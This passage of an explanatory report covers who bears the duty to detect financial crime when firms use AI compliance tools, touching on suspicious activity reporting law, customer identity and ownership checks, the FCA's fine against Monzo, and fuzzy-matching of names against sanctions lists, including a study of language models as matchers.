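# Who is responsible for detecting financial crime when firms use AI compliance tools

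## How detecting financial crime became a duty of firms

Anti-money-laundering (AML) law requires banks, brokers, payment firms and a growing list of other businesses to look for crime among their customers and report their suspicions to the state. Firms do much of the searching with software, and increasingly with artificial intelligence. In the United States, the duty began in 1970 with requirements to keep records and report cash transactions. It took its present form, a duty to report suspicions, in 1996.

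Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a chronology by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the US rules, divides it into three steps. The launderer puts the money into the financial system (placement), moves it between accounts to confuse the trail (layering), and brings it back as apparently clean wealth (integration). Sanctions evasion means using another name or a shell company to hide that money belongs to, or is meant for, a person, company or country that the government has put off limits. The money itself may be honestly earned. Fraud is taking money by deception, from the bank itself or from someone who pays through it. One account can show all three, since fraudsters need to launder what they take.

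The state sees very little financial crime as it happens. When FinCEN proposed the modern reporting rule in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official gazette, it gave two reasons for relying on firms. Launderers have to go to financial institutions, and employees there are more likely than officials to sense that a payment has no commercial reason. FinCEN concluded that no meaningful system of detection was possible without the institutions' cooperation.

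Five months later, in the final rule, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), FinCEN acknowledged a gap in that argument. A skilled launderer splits the money between several institutions so that none of them sees all of it. Each bank sees its own part closely, but only someone who collects reports from many banks can put the parts together, which is why the rule also created a single form and a single database.

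### From counting cash to reporting suspicion

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records that investigators could follow. Banks did not have to judge whether a customer was suspicious, and a teller could apply the $10,000 rule just by counting the cash.

Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, as part of the campaign against drug trafficking. The same law banned "structuring", which means splitting a cash deposit to stay under the reporting limit, and required banks to set up procedures for monitoring their own compliance. According to FinCEN's *BSA Timeline*, the bureau was created in 1990 because there were too few people and too little analysis to support financial investigations.

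By then banks were already reporting suspected crimes, but inconsistently. Each regulator had its own criminal referral form, and a bank sent copies to that regulator and to several law enforcement agencies, usually including the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authority's investigators. FinCEN wrote in the Federal Register that some banks instead ticked a "suspicious" box on the cash report, others telephoned a local federal office, and those unsure what to do filed everything. The Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992 gave the Treasury power to require reports of suspicious transactions, and a 1994 act required the Treasury to name a single recipient, for which it chose FinCEN. Other countries have similar bodies, known generally as financial intelligence units (FIUs).

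The suspicious activity report (SAR) replaced the old forms on April 1, 1996. FinCEN expected banks to file 15,000 reports a year, each taking about an hour. Those figures fit a system in which bank officers notice unusual activity themselves and write it up.

Other governments were moving the same way. In 1990 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries had set up, recommended that institutions be "permitted or required" to report their suspicions, so a country could comply without making reporting mandatory. A 1991 European directive went further and required firms to inform the authorities on their own initiative. FATF has since become the global standard-setter, and its standards now extend well beyond banks. *Whose Job is it to Protect the International Financial System?*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, describes customer checks and suspicion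 reports as duties of professional services providers too.

US regulators tried to go further in December 1998. According to ACLU's *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act*, their "Know Your Customer" proposals would have required banks to identify customers, establish the source of their funds, determine each customer's normal transactions, monitor accounts for departures from that pattern and report them. The agencies received more than 250,000 comments against the plan and withdrew it in 1999. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened customer identification, required due diligence procedures and extended the duty to run an AML program to all financial institutions, though the Treasury could exempt some of them or defer the requirement.

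Much of what the public rejected in 1998 is now in force. The main exception is the requirement to identify the source of every customer's funds, which Congress has limited to narrower cases such as large private banking accounts held for foreigners.

### The legal test

The present wording is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the online federal code of regulations. A bank must file a SAR on a transaction that a customer conducts or attempts through it, that involves or adds up to at least $5,000, and about which the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

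- the funds come from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such funds or to avoid a reporting requirement;
- someone designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules;
- the transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not what this customer would normally do, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

For money services businesses, such as money transmitters, the test is nearly the same but the floor is $2,000, as eCFR records.

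The most important words in the rule are "has reason to suspect", because they mean a bank can break the rule by failing to notice what it had good grounds to notice. Banks objected to the phrase in 1995 because it ascribes to them suspicions they never formed. FinCEN kept it, explaining that it brings "a concept of due diligence" into reporting. A missed crime is not automatically a violation, however, because FinCEN changed "shall" to "may" in the draft's wording on failures to report. It said it would consider both the particular failure and what that failure showed about the bank's compliance systems.

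Conduct can meet the third part of the test without any evidence of a crime. It only has to be out of the ordinary, so a bank needs some idea of what is ordinary. FinCEN's draft also covered conduct unusual for the customer's "class", but FinCEN dropped the phrase after commenters objected that it would push banks into comparing groups by personal characteristics. The rule does not prevent banks from choosing to make such comparisons.

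The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to identify one, for a maximum of 60. Ongoing laundering also requires an immediate telephone call. The 1995 draft counted the 60-day limit from the date of the transaction, but FinCEN changed the starting point to detection, partly because a bank's "compliance screening systems" might bring the facts to light later. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from liability to the people it reports.

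### The program, and the risk-based approach

Reporting is only the visible end of what a firm has to maintain. eCFR's *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks* lists the minimum for a bank:

1. internal controls to assure compliance;
2. independent testing, by the bank's own staff or outsiders;
3. a named person or persons in charge of day-to-day compliance;
4. training;
5. risk-based procedures for customer due diligence (CDD), which means understanding what the customer wants the account for, building a risk profile, monitoring for suspicious transactions and updating the customer's information.

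Compliance staff call these the five pillars. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) lists them in the case against Bank of America, where total penalties exceeded $1.21 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury.

"Risk-based" means that a firm puts more effort where it judges the risk to be higher and less elsewhere. FATF made this the first of its recommendations in 2012. Congress added it to the American statute through the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, so riskier customers and activities should now get more of a firm's effort than safer ones. A bank that spreads its effort evenly over every account therefore falls short of the statute's standard. The bank must also be able to defend its ranking of customers, because an examiner who disagrees with the ranking will also dispute the decisions based on it.

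Under the same statute, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the program remains with persons in the United States whom the Treasury and the supervisors can reach. A bank cannot transfer its legal responsibility to a vendor by buying the vendor's monitoring system.

### From customer check to liability

In practice, firms carry out this duty in a series of steps. Suppose a furniture importer opens a business account. The bank identifies the company and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), asks what the account is for and gives the customer a risk rating. It also compares the names with official lists of sanctioned people and entities, and keeps doing so as payments go through, which is called sanctions screening. The bank then uses transaction monitoring to search the account's activity for patterns that may indicate crime.

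When either system finds something, it raises an alert, a signal that a customer or transaction may need review. A person or an automated system then decides whether to close the alert or pass it on for investigation as a case. If the activity still seems suspicious after the investigation, the bank files a SAR, which law enforcement may or may not use. Supervisors, the authorities that examine firms' AML programs, review the bank's program later. A national bank's supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines the bank periodically and reports on how well the program works. The last step is to determine who is liable, and for what, if an earlier step has failed.

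Much of this depends on a system's threshold, the score or value at which it raises an alert or opens a case. For example, a rule might flag any customer who makes three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 in a week. It would flag a busy restaurant depositing its takings, which is a false positive (an innocent customer whom the system flags). It would miss a launderer who keeps each deposit to $7,900, a false negative. Lowering the bottom of the range to $7,000 would catch the launderer but also flag many more restaurants.

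A bank can more easily see that its system has wrongly flagged a restaurant than that it has missed a launderer. Reviewers see the alert about the restaurant, but nobody reviews the launderer unless the bank deliberately samples the activity its system didn't flag. Because the law doesn't require guilt, a suspicious activity report (SAR) about an innocent customer can still be proper if the bank had reason for suspicion when it filed.

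### Gatekeepers, police, or parties to the deal

Legal scholars call a private party a gatekeeper when it controls wrongdoers' access to something they need and the state holds it responsible for letting them through. *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (Gadinis and Mangels, 2016) argues that AML law is unusual among laws that govern gatekeepers. Most financial laws punish a gatekeeper that knowingly or negligently joins in a client's fraud. This gives the firm a reason not to learn too much, because it can keep a dubious client as long as it can deny knowledge. AML law instead requires firms to report suspicions. Suspicions arise early, when the firm has less at stake in the relationship, and a firm can form them even if it sees only part of the client's dealings. The firm can also assign the search to a compliance department, whose staff do not depend on that client for their careers.

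Gadinis and Mangels also say, based on archival material, that the industry embraced these duties when one might have expected it to resist. The public record is more mixed. A bankers' association challenged the 1970 act all the way to the Supreme Court, and the banks that wrote to FinCEN in 1995 welcomed the single form but objected that the test was too broad.

In *The Role of the Regulated Sector in the UK Anti-Money Laundering Framework*, Egan argues that scholars define "private police" too narrowly and should include firms with anti-money laundering duties. Tsingou argues in *New governors on the block* that compliance professionals have become "foot soldiers" in the fight against laundering, but that they also shape the content of the rules to protect their own interests.

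In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks complained that the Bank Secrecy Act made them government agents in the surveillance of citizens. The Supreme Court disagreed, and its opinion, reproduced by law.co, is still the best-known reply to that complaint. The Court reasoned that a bank is a party to any cheque drawn on it and profits from the public's acceptance of cheques, and that many banks had kept records of cheques before the law required them to. Congress had picked the most easily identifiable party to keep the records, much as it makes employers record wages and hours. On this view, monitoring customers is part of a bank's own business.

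That part of the judgment concerned records that stayed in the bank until an official obtained them through legal process. A bank sends a SAR to the state without being asked. FinCEN wrote in 1996 that the bank holds the supporting documents "in effect as agent for the Supervisory Agencies and FinCEN", so officials need no subpoena to get them. That phrase is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bank is only looking after its own interests. The Court's account fits fraud, where the bank often bears the loss, better than laundering, where the criminal can be a quiet and profitable customer. Still, a bank acting for the state has a freedom that police lack. After filing a report, it decides for itself whether to keep the customer, unless an authorised official instructs it otherwise in writing.

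### What has shifted, and what has not

Regulators have never watched transactions at the front line. They have written rules, received reports and examined firms. Saying that the state "outsourced" detection, or that responsibility is "shifting" to firms and their AI, wrongly suggests that the state once did the work. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Licensed detection agents*, an essay on a Leiden University blog, uses the word "outsourced" and judges that the arrangement is failing, because firms spend more than $200 billion a year on controls while the best available estimates put detection at under 1% of global laundering. Those estimates can only be rough, since they depend on a figure for all the laundering nobody found.

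The legal duty has been on firms throughout, though it has shifted from reporting cash transactions to reporting suspicious activity and now covers more kinds of business. Car dealers and the people who close real estate sales came under the cash-reporting rules in 1988. Certain investment advisers are due to start running AML programs and filing SARs on January 1, 2028, after a two-year delay described in National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date for Adviser AML Programs* (2026). Neither extension transferred a task from government officials to firms.

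Firms have gained much more discretion over how they meet the duty. The $10,000 cash rule gave them almost none. The Treasury deliberately left much more to their judgment in the SAR rule. It held in 1995 that no one could list every suspicious transaction, because commerce and laundering techniques both keep changing, and that it had to rely on what banks knew about their customers. The risk-based approach also let firms choose where to look hardest. The program changes that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would give them still more discretion.

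Judgment is moving too, but within the firm, from staff to software. AI has sped up this shift, but it began earlier than people tend to assume, since FinCEN was already calling bank screening systems crucial in 1996. Congress expects the shift to continue, and the statute requires FinCEN's director to publish descriptions of criminal patterns that include data firms can adapt "in algorithms if appropriate". The SAR rule requires a bank to examine the available facts before it accepts an innocent explanation, but does not specify that a person must do this. If software closes an alert and no one reviews it, the bank has only the software's examination of the facts.

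Banks collect far more information about their customers than they did in 1970, but some of the work has also moved to the government. The Treasury accepted in 1995 that reporting could not work unless the government also shared information in return, and the USA PATRIOT Act later required some sharing. The 2020 act went furthest in having the state collect information itself. Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* lists new federal requirements for disclosing who owns companies among the act's main aims. The Treasury has since ended that reporting for US companies, so a bank that wants to know who owns one has to find out for itself.

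## Checking who the customer is

Before finding out who owns a company, a bank has the simpler task of checking that the person applying exists and is who they claim to be. Branch staff used to do this by comparing the applicant's face with their passport. Online banks do it through the applicant's phone, and software makes most of the comparisons. The rest of customer due diligence is harder to automate because most of the answers come from the customer.

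One of the fullest public accounts of such a system is the *Final Notice* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined the online bank Monzo £21,091,300 in July 2025 for failures in its checks. The notice describes which checks Monzo ran, which it left out and what it later found among its customers.

### Documents and faces

US banks must run a written customer identification program. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), issued jointly with four other agencies, proposes a similar program for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency.

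In a typical online check, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and records a short video of their face. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number. It also compares the layout with a template for that type of document and looks for signs of editing. If the passport has a chip and the phone can read it, the app can also check the issuing government's digital signature.

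A face-matching model then turns the document photo and the video into two lists of numbers and measures how close they are. Above a set threshold, the system accepts them as the same person. A "liveness" check tests whether the camera is filming a living face rather than a photograph or a screen. Staff usually see only the cases the software can't settle, such as a blurred image or a borderline score. People also choose the threshold, so they decide how many honest applicants to risk turning away to keep impostors out.

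An identity check can wrongly reject far more people than it wrongly admits. As an invented example, suppose a million people apply and 1% of them present a fake. A system that stops 95% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants will admit 500 impostors and turn away 19,800 honest people. Those 500 impostors are as hard to detect as missed launderers. Published counts of deepfake attempts therefore need careful reading, because they can include only the fakes that somebody caught.

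Generative AI weakens this comparison because a forger can produce both the image of a document and a matching video of a face, so the software compares two things made by the same person. Some forgers play the video on a screen held up to the camera. Others use "injection", which feeds synthetic video directly into the app in place of the camera's picture. A liveness check that looks for the edges or glare of a screen won't find any in injected video. Better detectors help until the forgeries improve. A more durable defence is to check the applicant's claim against something the forger doesn't control, such as the digital signature on a passport chip or a record held by another institution.

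Even a perfect face match proves only that two pictures show the same person, not whether that person already has an account. In 2020, the FCA required Monzo to appoint an independent reviewer, who found 4,213 active customers who had joined more than once, 36 of them more than four times. Two customers whom Monzo had expelled over financial crime concerns were back with active accounts and a clean risk rating.

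To catch such people, a firm must compare each applicant with every existing customer, which is a much harder test. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search through five million customers would produce an average of five wrong matches per applicant. Someone has to sort these out, and Monzo's own review found that its manual process for handling duplicate flags was prone to error and that nobody checked the quality of the work.

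### Registers and lists

The firm next compares what the applicant typed with outside records. Monzo's version, the "2+2 check", compared name, date of birth and home address with data from credit reference agencies. Matching software has to allow for misspellings, old addresses and changed surnames, and staff deal with the partial matches.

Monzo stopped requiring this check in early 2019. About 20% of its existing current account customers had failed it, and the bank concluded that failing was not a reliable sign of criminality. But among customers it considered higher-risk, 47% had failed. If 5% of customers were higher-risk (an invented share), nearly nine in ten of those who failed would still be ordinary people, many of whom had perhaps just moved house. That is a good reason not to refuse people automatically for failing, but it doesn't justify dropping the check, because failure was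 more than twice as common among higher-risk customers as among customers overall.

A more direct test is to screen customers against a shared fraud database. In August 2018, Monzo screened a random sample of 69,685 customers against the database run by CIFAS, a British fraud prevention service. Of these, 8.72% matched, which CIFAS regards as a high rate. Monzo did not adopt the check for new customers until July 2020.

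Banks also check names against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons, who are people holding prominent public office. Their relatives and close associates get similar scrutiny. Monzo bought its list of politically exposed persons from an outside provider and had no definition of its own, so its staff had no consistent way to overrule the provider. When the bank later reviewed 461 of these relationships, it removed the label from 145 because those customers had never met the definition. The FCA attributed the weakness to Monzo, although the reviewer didn't consider the missing definition a breach in itself.

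### Tracing the owners

When the customer is a company, the bank has to identify the people who own or control it. In the US, this means each person who owns 25% or more, directly or indirectly, and one person who controls the company. Software can collect company filings, draw the chain of ownership and multiply the percentages along it, and language models can extract names from long or foreign-language documents.

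A holding company owns 60% of the furniture importer, and one woman owns half of the holding company. Her indirect share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the bank must identify her. If she moves a tenth of the holding company's shares to a cousin, her share falls to 24% and the bank no longer has to identify her as an owner, though she may run the business as before. A person still has to judge whether the cousin is a real investor or a front, and whether a trust or a side agreement gives control to somebody else.

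The rule requires little of that judgment. A bank must verify the identity of the people the company names, but a front man with a genuine passport would pass, because the bank may take the company's word about who its owners are unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

### One risk rating

The bank then combines what it knows into a risk rating. Many banks score each factor, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. In the invented scheme below, scores run from 0 to 10 and the weights add up to 10, so the highest total is 100. The importer is a US company, but it buys its furniture in a country that the bank considers high-risk. The application form has a field for where the company is registered, but none for where it buys its goods.

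| Factor | Weight | Score as recorded | Points | Correct score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| Product (account with foreign transfers) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Customer type (private company with a holding company above it) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected activity | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | | | **40** | | **61** |

The bank treats a customer who scores below 35 as low-risk, runs the basic checks and leaves the rest to automated updates. For scores from 35 to 59, it also asks for documents, such as invoices, that support the customer's stated activity. For scores of 60 or above, it applies enhanced due diligence: staff establish where the money comes from, a senior manager approves the account, and the monitoring system raises alerts at lower values.

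If the software uses the country where the importer is registered, the importer scores 40 and sends in a few invoices. If it uses the country the importer trades with, the score is 61 and a manager has to approve the importer. If the form leaves the country blank and the software counts a blank as zero, the score is 34 and the importer is rated low-risk because the bank knows less about it. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, so testing the calculation would not find the problem. An error that made the score too high would put an honest importer through weeks of questions.

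Some banks rate customers' risk with a machine-learning model instead of fixed weights. The model can pick up combinations of factors that a weighted sum misses, but it learns from the customers the bank happened to catch, and staff may struggle to explain its ratings to an examiner. Under either method, people choose the inputs, set the boundaries between risk bands and decide on the high-risk cases. Some rules override the score. For example, British regulations require enhanced checks on politically exposed persons, although the FCA expects a lighter version of these checks for those who are British and have no other risk factors.

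### Keeping the file current

Customers' risk ratings go out of date. Banks have traditionally reviewed files on a timetable, perhaps every year for high-risk customers and every five years for low-risk ones, so a file can be wrong for years, and staff spend much of their time confirming that nothing has changed. With continuous updating, software monitors company registers, news and the account itself, and recalculates the rating when something changes, such as a director leaving or payments starting to go to a new country. Language models can sort the news and discard stories about other people with the same name. An employee decides whether the change matters and, if necessary, asks the customer about it.

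Banks have sometimes hesitated to ask customers about their transactions, for fear of revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a September 2026 joint statement from US regulators confirms that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists.

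Triggers work only for changes that appear in a source the software monitors. The sale of a private company in the United States often doesn't appear in one, so it matters who besides the bank keeps a record of the owners.

### Who records the owners of US companies

US banks have collected company owners' names under a rule that FinCEN adopted in 2016. In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress added a second source by requiring companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. The reporting rule covered about 32 million companies when it took effect in January 2024, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Treasury stopped enforcing it against US companies in March 2025, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemption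 permanent on August 14, 2026. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still have to report, and they leave out any owner who is a US person. FinCEN also plans to delete what US persons have already filed.

The banks' own duty did not change. In the interim version of the rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the Treasury reasoned that banks' checks at account opening would offset some of the risk of exempting companies. But banks lost a record they might have compared with their customers' answers, and FinCEN conceded that institutions with access to its database would find fewer companies in it.

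In February 2026 FinCEN reduced how often banks must check who owns a company. Until then, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened another account. Now it must do so only when the relationship starts, when it learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk-based procedures call for it (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). FinCEN judged that the change was unlikely to undermine the risk-based framework, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government. The repeat checks were clumsy and irritated customers, but they could reveal that a company had changed hands even when nobody suspected it.

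On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the customer due diligence rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two further changes. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number, and the rule would confirm that they may ask about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors warrant it. WilmerHale advises caution because Congress, the states or a later administration might examine a bank's reasons for asking.

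The American Bankers Association had strongly supported the February relief but wanted to study the new proposal before commenting (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule*, 2026). The FDIC (2026), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, welcomed the proposal. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

### Should the state rely on banks for this?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described financial institutions as "on the front lines" when he announced the November proposal (quoted in Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief*, 2026). There is a real case for putting them there, because a shell company is of limited use to a launderer until it has an account, and a bank can refuse to open one until the company answers its questions. Once the account is open, the bank also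 sees how the company behaves.

Reporting to the government, by contrast, imposed a cost on every company to find a few bad ones. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, or about $680 per company. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the repeal as relief for millions of law-abiding owners.

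Some of that saving may not be real. FinCEN's economists noted in a footnote to the interim rule that if a bank needs the same information anyway, the cost falls only to the extent that the bank can do the work more cheaply. The bigger objection is that a bank knows only about its own customers. An investigator has to work out which bank to ask, and a company that holds a house or a yacht but has no US account may not appear in any bank's files. A bank also doesn't see a company when it is created. FinCEN had itself argued in 2022 that a report made at that point gives additional insight into the original owners.

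Firms in Britain must report material discrepancies between what they learn from a customer and the records at Companies House, the public company register. US banks have no comparable federal record of who owns most domestic companies.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the August rule on October 27, 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) argues that FinCEN has exempted 99.9% of businesses from a law that Congress passed with bipartisan support, and that the deletion, due by February 2027, could destroy evidence of unsolved crimes. The Treasury says the act allows it to exempt whole classes of companies, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The suit changes nothing for now, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue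 to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that reporting could return if the states win.

Neither side can estimate the reports' value, and FinCEN admitted in 2025 that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to do so. Even so, the objections look stronger than the defence, because most of the arguments in favour of banks support having them check owners, which they would do with or without a government register. Relying on banks alone also assumes that every bank does the checking.

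### Growth without questions at Monzo

For nearly two years, until August 2020, Monzo's procedures for business customers did not provide for verifying every beneficial owner. It later had to verify about 19,198 owners and controllers of companies that were already customers.

Monzo was growing fast, from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later, and it wanted people to open accounts with as little "friction" as possible. Between October 2018 and August 2020, the period the FCA criticised most, it did not ask applicants what their accounts were for. For almost all of that time, applicants only had to pass the face and document check. Monzo served only UK residents, but its software checked little more than whether the postcode was British, and customers gave addresses such as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. Dropping the address check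 did not contradict official guidance at the time, but it left Monzo unable to confirm that its customers lived in the UK.

Monzo rated customers' risk with the same lack of information. Every personal customer began at "No Identified Risk", and most stayed there. The rating didn't use occupation, expected activity, or data Monzo already held, such as tax residency and IP address. Staff sometimes ignored damaging news stories about a customer unless something else had also raised a flag, because the news search produced so many false positives.

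Monzo's argument for this approach came from an internal review, which had concluded that customers' account activity and connections predicted crime better than questions asked at the start. That may well be true, and the FCA accepts that the approach was initially thought appropriate for a small bank with simple products. But in December 2017 the FCA had asked Monzo how it could get meaningful results from monitoring without knowing what activity to expect. Monzo's own compliance staff repeated the warning in 2018 and 2019, and in one report called the gap a regulatory breach. Very few of the monitoring rules used the risk ratings anyway.

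In August 2020, at the FCA's request, Monzo accepted a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers. The bank had no clear definition of "high-risk", so the FCA supplied one in 19 parts, which Monzo had to build into its software but implemented incompletely. For instance, it failed to apply the new controls to applications already in progress, and it accepted people whose phones it had already linked to at least two other customers. By June 2022 it had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the ban, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. When it reviewed 217,000 existing customers in early 2022, it ended its relationship with 44,163 of them.

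The FCA lifted the restrictions in February 2025, by which time Monzo had rebuilt much of its system. The fine would have been £30,130,475 without a 30% discount for settling early. The FCA had added £10 million to the figure for the repeated breaches of the ban (Regulation Tomorrow, *Financial crime controls in the spotlight*, 2025). The fine was the FCA's tenth in four years against a bank for weak financial crime controls.

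## Screening names and payments against sanctions lists

Sanctions screening has a definite answer, because a person either is or isn't under sanctions, whereas two careful banks can estimate the same customer's risk differently. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the main American sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List.

Transaction monitoring has no such list, and it usually takes place after the money has moved, when the bank has weeks to report. A sanctions check may have to stop the payment itself. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) compare the duty to stopping a bouncing ball once it comes into the bank's possession. If a customer tells the bank to send money to a listed person, the bank must freeze (or "block") the money. If the customer tells it to pay an unlisted person in Iran, the bank must reject the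 transfer without freezing the money. In both cases, it must tell OFAC within 10 business days. A customer who only asks whether such a payment is allowed triggers neither duty.

Instant payments leave banks very little time to check them against sanctions lists. In September 2022 guidance, OFAC encouraged the designers of instant payment systems to let banks pull a doubtful payment out of automatic processing to investigate it. OFAC left each bank to decide whether and how to screen instant payments, based on its own risks. Purely domestic payments generally carry less sanctions risk, because OFAC expects US banks to have already screened their own customers.

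### Liability without intent

US civil liability for sanctions breaches is strict (Clifford Chance, 2022), so a bank that pays a listed person has committed a violation whatever it knew or intended, and however good its software was. By contrast, a bank that misses a launderer may still have complied with the suspicious activity rule if it had no reason for suspicion.

How careful a firm was still matters when OFAC decides how to respond to a violation. OFAC considers all the circumstances before taking enforcement action against a bank that only passed a payment between two others, according to its *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*. Sanctions law also applies to businesses other than banks. In February 2026 IMG Academy, a school known for athletics, agreed to pay $1.72 million over enrolment payments that apparently breached counternarcotics sanctions, according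 to Mondaq's *OFAC Enforcement Update*.

Strict liability gives banks a reason to flag too much, because they can be penalized for missing a match, while much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the customer whose payment they stopped.

### How software compares names

One name can have many spellings. Russian, Arabic and Chinese names have no single form in the Roman alphabet, and people mistype and abbreviate names in every language. An exact comparison would miss these variants, so banks use "fuzzy" matching, which measures how similar two names are.

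Before comparing a name with an entry on a sanctions list, the software cleans both names. It converts them to lower case, removes punctuation, expands abbreviations such as "Ltd" and puts names from other scripts into Roman letters. Cleaning causes some errors. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, give the example of "St", which can mean "street" or "saint", so a rule that always expands it to "street" will turn "St Mary's Lane" into "Street Mary's Lane".

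Next, the software computes a similarity score. The simplest method uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. Sanction Scanner's *Fuzzy Matching in Anti-Money Laundering Screening* gives the usual formula, which divides the distance by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1.

Suppose the list contains an invented man, Arkadi Belenov, whose passport spells his name Arkady Belenoff. Turning the first spelling into the second takes three edits: changing "i" to "y", changing "v" to "f" and adding another "f". The longer spelling has 15 characters, including the space, so the similarity is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80, or 80 out of 100. The bank also has a customer called Arkadi Belov, who has no connection to him.

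| List entry | Name on the account | Edits | Score | Alert at 75? | Alert at 85? | Alert at 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkadi Belenov | Arkady Belenoff (the listed man) | 3 | 80 | Yes | No | No |
| Arkadi Belenov | Arkadi Belov (unrelated) | 2 | 86 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arkadi Petrovich Belenov | Arkady Belenoff (the listed man) | 13 | 46 | No | No | No |

With a loose threshold of 75, the bank flags both the listed man and the innocent one. With a strict threshold of 90 it flags neither, and at 85 it flags only the innocent man. No threshold on this score can flag the listed man without also flagging the innocent one, because the innocent man's name is closer to the list entry. In the last row, the list includes a middle name that the passport leaves out, which sharply lowers the true match's score.

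Other methods fix some of these problems. Jaro-Winkler counts the characters two names share and gives extra weight to the beginning, where variants of the same name differ less often. Token methods split names into words and sort them, so "Belenov Arkadi" matches "Arkadi Belenov". Phonetic methods, such as Soundex, compare how names sound. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, the office's public search combines Jaro-Winkler with Soundex. OFAC added another algorithm in 2021.

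Banks must choose the threshold themselves. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one even for users of its own tool, because the facts of each search differ. But it does count bad choices against firms in later enforcement cases. According to *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, OFAC treated "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor in its case against the payment company Payoneer, and it cited fuzzy logic failures after the money transmitter MoneyGram processed transactions for blocked people in federal prisons.

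### Deciding whether a match is real

A high score only raises an alert. Someone then has to compare the other details, such as date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and address. If Belov is 30 years younger than the man on the list and was born in another country, the bank can clear him quickly. If Belenoff's date and place of birth both match the entry, the difference in spelling matters little.

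Banks often keep a "false hit list" of matches they have cleared, so that the same customer doesn't raise the same alert every day. BCLP's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* (2026) reports OFAC's warning that these lists become unreliable unless firms review them. If OFAC later lists another man called Belov, an old entry on the false hit list could suppress the alert about him.

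OFAC used to tell firms to call its hotline if a likely match showed several similarities. Since September 9, 2026, it has declined to confirm either matches or false positives. The revised text, which *OFAC FAQ 5* reproduces alongside the old one, says a firm may go ahead if it "can reasonably determine the match is not valid" and should keep records of how it decided. An editor's note there says this is apparently OFAC's first such statement and interprets the wording as tolerating some risk of error.

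This shifts a little judgment from the state to firms, which is rare in this field. If a bank makes a reasonable mistake, the guidance should help it when OFAC considers a penalty. But the bank is still strictly liable, so it now bears the legal risk of a decision it could previously check with the regulator.

### Language models as matchers

Allen and Hatfield, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether large language models judge similarity better than conventional methods. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025 and paired each with four alternatives, making 2,756 pairs. The alternatives were an identical copy, a random entry, a plausible variant of the same name or address, and a deceptively similar but different one. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp."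 GPT-4o helped write the variants, and the researchers reviewed them.

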